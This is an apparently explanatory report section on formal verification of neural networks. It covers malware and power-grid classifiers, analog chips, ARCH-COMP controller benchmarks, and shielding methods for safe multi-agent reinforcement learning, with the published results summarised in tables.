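| All | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Discrete only | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| Continuous only | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

NNV's counts were the same or up to seven lower. The published tables do not separate refuted cases from undecided ones. For the network with no hidden layer, the remaining cases are probably real failures, because that network has no ReLUs to approximate and the two tools agreed on all of its counts.

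Many of the changes in the "all" rows are impossible. For example, one measurement records whether a program has a debug section, a yes-or-no value that cannot change by 0.1%. Robinette and colleagues conclude that the choice of measurements matters a great deal, since restricting the changes to discrete and continuous measurements raised the share proved from 19% to 96% on the simplest network. But the dataset has only 34 discrete measurements and five continuous ones, so the restriction also held more than 98% of the inputs fixed, and much of the improvement may come from giving the attacker less to change.

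Real attacks differ from both versions. Appending harmless data to a file changes its size, byte counts and hashes together, possibly by much more than 0.1%. Attackers also want malicious programs to pass as harmless, but the published figures combine that error with the opposite one, in which harmless programs are classified as malicious.

The second kind of detector turns each byte of a malicious program into a grey pixel, shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels and assigns it to one of 25 malware families. Depending on the tool and the network, between 85% and 94% of 125 images were proved robust to pixel changes of 1/255, and between 62% and 82% to changes of 3/255. Results varied widely by family. At 2/255, NNV proved all five Skintrim.N images robust on every network but none of the five Autorun.K images, although Autorun.K had more training examples. A change of 1/255, invisible in a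 photograph, can turn one program instruction into another, so few of the altered images would correspond to working malware.

### Power grids

In a power grid, physical laws can exclude some of the impossible inputs. If the equation g(x) = 0 expresses the law, the property becomes

for all x in X with g(x) = 0, f(x) is in Y.

Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction and 60 and 40 flow out along two lines. If each value can vary by 5, an ordinary verifier also includes the case where 105 flow in and only 55 and 35 flow out, leaving 15 megawatts unaccounted for. If a network relied on the difference between inflow and outflow, the verifier would let that difference vary by up to 15 in either direction, when it is actually always zero. A linear law like this one is easy to add to the constraints of a star set. The equations for alternating current are harder because they multiply voltages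 together and involve sines and cosines. A verifier has to enclose them in simpler constraints, and looser constraints rule out fewer impossible inputs.

Whether the specification should include conservation of energy depends on what the change represents. Real flows obey the law, but a faulty or hacked meter could report 105, 55 and 35, and a proof that assumed the law would not cover those readings. Xu and Wang want to protect grids from both disturbances and cyberattacks, so they would need to treat the two separately. Their 2024 project slide, which gives aims but no results, also lists locating faults and helping with planning decisions among the intended uses.

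In related work under the Vanderbilt group's own award, Tumlin and colleagues tested three types of graph neural network, whose structure follows the connections of the grid, on a standard test system with 24 nodes. For 10 cases per type, they varied the power at each node by amounts from 0.00001 to 0.01 in the network's units and checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within safe limits. They plot the share of voltages proved safe, but don't separate those whose safety was refuted from those left undecided. Varying the power at each node independently is reasonable here because customers switch equipment on and off without coordinating. A network that takes voltages and currents as inputs would need the physical constraints more, because those quantities depend on one another.

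### Analog chips

In analog in-memory computing, the network's own weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals, are uncertain. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, so the weight changes when the conductance drifts. Applying voltages to a grid of these devices produces currents that add up along shared wires, which lets the chip multiply and add in one step.

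For example, the output of the two-input network from the previous section never exceeds 2 when every weight is exact. If each of the four weights in the first layer can be off by 1%, the output can reach 2.04, so a proof that it never exceeds 2 would not apply to the chip. The weaker property that the output never exceeds 2.5 holds until the errors exceed 12.5%.

A verifier can account for drift in the chip's weights by letting them vary within a range, but a network usually has far more weights than inputs. Tumlin and colleagues tested this approach on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and about 800,000 weights in its first layer alone, varying the weights of one layer at a time. When the weights in a later layer could change by up to 0.2% of their range, roughly the error from rounding them to 8 bits, NNV proved that 69 of 100 images kept the right label. An older method proved this for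 13, and each method left the rest undecided. The test, also from Vanderbilt, is easier than the problem on an analog chip, where weights in every layer can drift at once.

The in-memory computing project aims to deal with such chips directly. According to the abstract on OpenGrants, the team planned to use reinforcement learning and other methods to design the grids of devices automatically, and to verify the circuits before making them. Cady also listed checks on the performance of chips in use. The abstract and the slide describe plans and contain no measured results.

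### The investigators' own assessment

*2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* (Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli, 2025) collects the notes from the discussion groups at the programme's 2024 meeting. Almost every group found it hard to write accurate specifications, especially in less-studied fields. Groups also named scale and ease of use as major obstacles.

One AI group suggested dealing with scale by working on surrogate problems, which are easier stand-ins for the real ones and might interest AI researchers. The X-rays in DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's study are an example, with 784 pixels each, compared with 262,144 in the lung images that Hashemi and colleagues used. Work on the smaller images can improve the tools and reveal bad specifications, but a proof about the small network does not apply to the large one.

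Another AI group proposed asking what a system is most likely to do instead of everything it could do. Vanderbilt's statistical method already takes this approach. Tumlin and colleagues used it to verify three properties of TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, in about two minutes each, with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of sampled inputs were covered. The method suits ordinary variation such as scanner noise, provided the samples resemble what the scanner produces, but it is a poor fit for malware because attackers search for inputs it doesn't cover.

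Some participants wanted to verify properties beyond correctness, such as fairness. Tumlin and colleagues used NNV to check the fairness of two networks trained on US census data. They proved that changing only a sensitive attribute could not alter the prediction for 89% of the people checked on one network and 87% on the other. When the other attributes could also shift by up to 0.1, the figures fell to 22% and 27%. Choosing 0.1 is both a technical decision and a judgement about which people count as similar.

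Participants found it hard to fund the years of maintenance that better tools need. The group on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, welcomed FMitF's grants for turning prototypes into usable tools but said the scheme "does not go far enough". The group also asked who would use a safety certificate and what they would need from it.

Kosaian and colleagues report interest in having AI draft specifications, though someone would still have to judge whether a draft was right. One group on computer networks suggested learning from outages and other failures, since a failure that the specification allowed shows where the specification is too weak. Another networks group noted that it had no core networking researchers.

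## Experiments with controllers and agents that learn

A neural network that controls a car affects its own next inputs, so a verifier has to analyze the network and the car together as a closed loop.

### Following the loop

Engineers usually describe such a system by an equation of the form

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u),

where x is the physical state (positions and speeds, for example), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the network's command, which normally stays fixed until the next decision. Closed-loop reachability analysis starts from a set X₀ of possible states. The verifier first computes a set U₀ containing every command the network could give in those states, using star sets, linear bounds or something similar. It then encloses every state the system could pass through before the next decision, starting anywhere in X₀ and under any command in U₀. If none of those states is unsafe, the states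 at the end of the period form X₁, and the verifier repeats the process from there.

Each enclosure is a little too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. Suppose a cart's position x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −x/2, and the next position is x + u. The true position halves at every step, so after ten steps the cart is within 0.001 of the origin. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between u and x, so it gives bounds of −0.5 to 0.5 for u and −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. The range grows by half at every step, reaching about −58 to 58 after ten steps.

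A failed proof does not settle whether the system is safe, because the enclosure may contain unsafe states that the system never reaches. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to repair a controller, changing its commands only in selected regions until the verifier can certify it.

### The annual comparison of tools

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. In the 2024 edition, researchers applied five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach and Vanderbilt's NNV) to 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, 2024).

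CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control systems, limits the excess by tracking how the command depends on the state. It combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the physical motion. In the cart example, a linear bound would give x + u = x/2 exactly. Real networks and motion are not linear, so some excess remains, which CROWN-Reach reduces by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. GoTube avoids passing errors from step to step, but its result holds only up to a chosen level of statistical confidence.

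Unlike VNN-COMP, ARCH-COMP does not score or rank the tools. The organisers report better verification results than in 2023 and speed-ups of up to ten times. JuliaReach and NNV became faster on versions of TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart attached to a spring.

NSF's record of the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* lists four awards, of which only Vanderbilt's 2220401 is a confirmed FMitF award. That award supported a shared test of tools from several countries, including CORA, GoTube and JuliaReach, which came from groups outside the United States.

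*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and the Georgia Institute of Technology's immrax. NNV did not take part, although Vanderbilt researchers led the report.

### What the equations leave out

In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which then slows down. The verifier has to show that for the next five seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap never falls below

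10 + 1.4 × (the following car's speed),

which is 52 metres at the starting speed. This is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision, since a gap of 50 metres would already break it.

The proof covers only the case where the car ahead brakes under a constant command of −2 metres per second squared. An emergency stop can be several times harder. The equations include air drag but leave out hills, wet roads and errors in the distance sensor, so a real car could still crash in conditions the proof does not cover.

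Researchers can allow for some of this by letting the model behave in more than one way. VerticalCAS, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, lets the pilot choose any of three accelerations when the system reports no conflict. A proof must cover all three choices, which makes it more useful but enlarges the sets of possible states that the verifier must track. In the model, the other aircraft still flies level on a constant course.

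Tools applied to the same benchmark may analyse different models. Immrax cannot yet represent a command that stays fixed between decisions, so its developers model the network as responding continuously. A proof about that model may not hold for a controller that updates ten times a second.

### Shields for robots that cannot communicate

Northeastern's project instead focuses on preventing unsafe actions while an agent is still learning. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a proof about the finished agent comes too late to prevent accidents during training. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, Tripakis and Amato (2024) divide the work into shields for groups of agents, "safety coaches" to guide the agents' training, and better ways of modelling their surroundings. The main published results concern shields.

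Suppose two robots arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane passage, and each can enter or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe: either robot enters while the other waits, or both wait. A central shield that sees both robots' choices can permit all three. Robots that cannot communicate need separate lists of permitted actions, fixed in advance, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe:

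A₁ × A₂ ⊆ S,

where A₁ and A₂ are the lists and S is the set of safe joint actions. If both lists included "enter", both robots might enter at once. One robot must therefore give up that option. If robot 2 always waits and robot 1 may do either, two joint actions remain, and no other pair of lists allows more. The shield would also let both robots wait forever. They have to learn to move from the rewards they receive for reaching their goals.

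The idea predates the FMitF award. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis first build a central shield from a model of the environment. Their software marks the unsafe states and removes every action that could lead to one. If a state has no actions left, it counts as unsafe too, and the process repeats until nothing changes. Repeating the process matters for moving vehicles because a car heading for a cliff can become unable to stop long before it reaches the edge. The software then divides the central shield into separate lists.

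Splitting the central shield into separate lists ruled out few additional actions in tests. Two agents on a grid, each with five possible actions, have 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.3 of these on average and the separate lists permitted 22.1. No shielded agent broke the safety rules, while unshielded agents that could not observe each other's speeds averaged up to 116 violations per 100 test episodes. NSF lists *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* under award 2044993, a CAREER grant, so the FMitF project started from these results rather than producing them.

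### Choosing rules when agents see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to have the same safety-relevant information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) removed this requirement in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, which they credit to FMitF award 2319500.

A small example with two robots shows the difficulty. Each robot must turn left or right. In situation A they are safe only if they turn the same way, and in situation B only if they turn opposite ways. Robot 1 can tell A from B, but robot 2 cannot.

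| Situation | One safe rule | The other safe rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both turn left | Both turn right |
| B | Robot 1 left, robot 2 right | Robot 1 right, robot 2 left |

Choosing the first rule in both rows leaves robot 2 stuck, because it would have to turn left in A and right in B without knowing which it was in. Choosing "both turn left" for A and "robot 1 right, robot 2 left" for B solves the problem, because robot 2 then always turns left and only robot 1 has to adapt.

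Real problems have thousands of states, too many to try every combination of rules. Melcer and colleagues therefore express the choice as a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Some variables record which rule applies in each state, and others record whether an agent may take a given action after a given observation. The conditions require every state to have a rule. If the chosen rule leaves out an action, the agent may not take that action after any observation it could receive in that state. Every observation must also leave the agent at least one action. In the example, the first rule for A forbids robot 2 to turn right and the first rule for B forbids it to turn left, which breaks the last condition, so the solver has to choose a different pair.

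No program can decide in every case whether a safe set of separate shields exists. This program always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists, such as one that relies on a longer memory.

Memory often helps. An agent that sees only positions, for example, needs two in a row to tell how fast another agent is moving. Melcer and colleagues therefore replace each observation with a short sequence of recent ones and run the same procedure. Longer sequences make the problem much larger. On a 6-by-6 grid, it has about 15,000 variables without memory, 603,000 with one remembered observation and 26 million with two. The running time on a laptop rises from less than 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds and then to 4.5 minutes.

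### The price of safety

Melcer and colleagues tested the shields on pairs of simulated agents. Agents typically earned 100 points for reaching their goals and lost 1 point per step and 30 for a collision. The rewards in the table are averages over 50 training runs with different random seeds, discounted so that later points count for less. All agents started from random positions, and the two grid tasks used the same map, called ISR.

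| Task | What each agent observes | Reward, separate SAT shields | Reward, central shield | Reward, no shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Col | Both positions | 30.1 | 31.1 | 28.1 | 0.9 |
| Particle-P-V | Relative position and velocity | 50.0 | 51.7 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| Particle-P | Relative position only | 27.6 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 69.2 |
| Nearby-Obs | The other agent only within two squares | 45.0 | 61.8 | 5.6 | 113.4 |

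Shielded agents had no violations in any test. They also avoided unsafe actions during training, while unshielded agents took hundreds of thousands. The results suggest that shielding reduced rewards only slightly on the first two tasks and may have increased them on the others, though the ISR map is a favourable case for Nearby-Obs. On another map, SUNY, all the agents with random starts averaged −49.0, with or without a shield, and the score did not vary between runs. The shielded agents there were safe, but apparently none of the agents with random starts learned to reach their goals.

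The drawback is clearer in Flashlight, the hardest task. Agents must move at every step and can see only adjacent squares. Either agent can switch on a light that reveals the other up to five squares away, but the light works for one step and then has to recharge. The 2022 method and a simpler version of the new one, which picks rules without a SAT solver, fail to produce a shield for this task. The table gives average rewards over 10 runs from random starts.

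| Grid | Recharge steps | No memory | One remembered observation | Two remembered observations | Central shield | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 × 6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
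| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | — | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | — | 14.5 | 18.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | — | 38.9 | 49.8 | 6.4 |

On the smaller grid, unshielded agents always earned more reward than agents with separate shields, and the difference grew as the light took longer to recharge. Remembering a sighting of the other agent helps for only a step or two, because after that the other agent could be almost anywhere and the shield has to block most moves. When recharging took six steps, remembering a second observation recovered much of the lost reward.

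On the larger grid, shielding with one remembered observation appears to work better than no shield at the two shorter recharge times, but the unshielded results varied so much between runs that chance could explain both differences. With a recharge time of four, the shielded agents did far worse. Melcer and colleagues leave that case out of their main table and report it in an appendix.

### The guarantee and its model

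The zero violations with these shields follow from a theorem that holds for any learning algorithm and any number of episodes. It requires that all the agents use their shields and that the model include everything that can happen in the real environment. The model may also include events that cannot happen. For Flashlight, Melcer and colleagues ignore the battery's charge and allow the light to fail whenever an agent tries to switch it on. This is safe because it only means that the shield also guards against failures that cannot occur. Had they assumed that the light always works, the shield could have allowed actions that depend on a sighting the agent might never get.

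A model can also be too crude. If it treats all distances of two or more squares as the same, the software may find no shield, because it cannot tell a nearby agent from a distant one. Choosing the right level of detail takes skill, and mistakes are easy to make. In the 2022 study, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got them right, even though the models were of simple games with known rules. A warehouse or a road would be much harder to model.

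Central shields are also hard to scale because their size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. All these tests used two agents. Ten agents with five actions each would have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

### Shields learned from experience

When nobody can supply a model, agents can try to learn a shield from their mistakes. Tripakis and Amato assume here that the training environment can tolerate a limited number of violations, as a simulator can. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis developed such a method in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and NSF's record of the paper lists FMitF award 2319500.

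Each agent has a neural network that scores its own actions between 0 and 1, and the shield permits those scoring above 0.5. The software divides each agent's scores by the highest one, so at least one action always scores 1 and remains available. For two agents in state s, the training procedure combines the scores as

F(s, a₁, a₂) = max(D(s, a₁, a₂), min(F₁(s, a₁), F₂(s, a₂))),

where F₁ and F₂ are the agents' scores and D is another network. It adjusts all three networks so that F is close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones.

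At the one-lane passage, F must be near 0 when both robots enter. The smaller of their two scores for entering must then also be near 0, so at least one robot's shield blocks it from entering. Suppose robot 2 is blocked. Robot 2 could still enter safely while robot 1 waits, so F should be near 1 for that combination, but robot 2's low score keeps the minimum near 0. D can make up the difference. After training, the robots use only F₁ and F₂, so they do not need to communicate.

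Melcer and colleagues ran ten trials on a grid and on each of two kitchen layouts from the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped space. In every setting, the average number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. On the grid, the shielded agents also earned more points than unshielded ones, which had learned to collide at once because they lost points at each step and a collision ended the episode. In the kitchens, shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded agents, which kept colliding until late in training. Agents given a large penalty for collisions in the kitchens learned nothing useful.

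Unlike the zeros of the earlier shields, these zeros are observations from ten trials. The argument that one robot will always block an unsafe combination holds only if F is accurate for that combination, and training cannot ensure this for situations that the agents have rarely or never met. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (2025), a doctoral summary from the project, says the aim is to "completely prevent" violations where a model is available, but only to maximise safety where one is not.

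The learned method also assumes that every agent can see the whole state and that a safe action always exists. The second assumption fails when, for example, a car is already moving too fast to stop. Melcer and colleagues suggest training another network to recognise such states so that the shield could block the actions that lead to them, but they leave this to future work.
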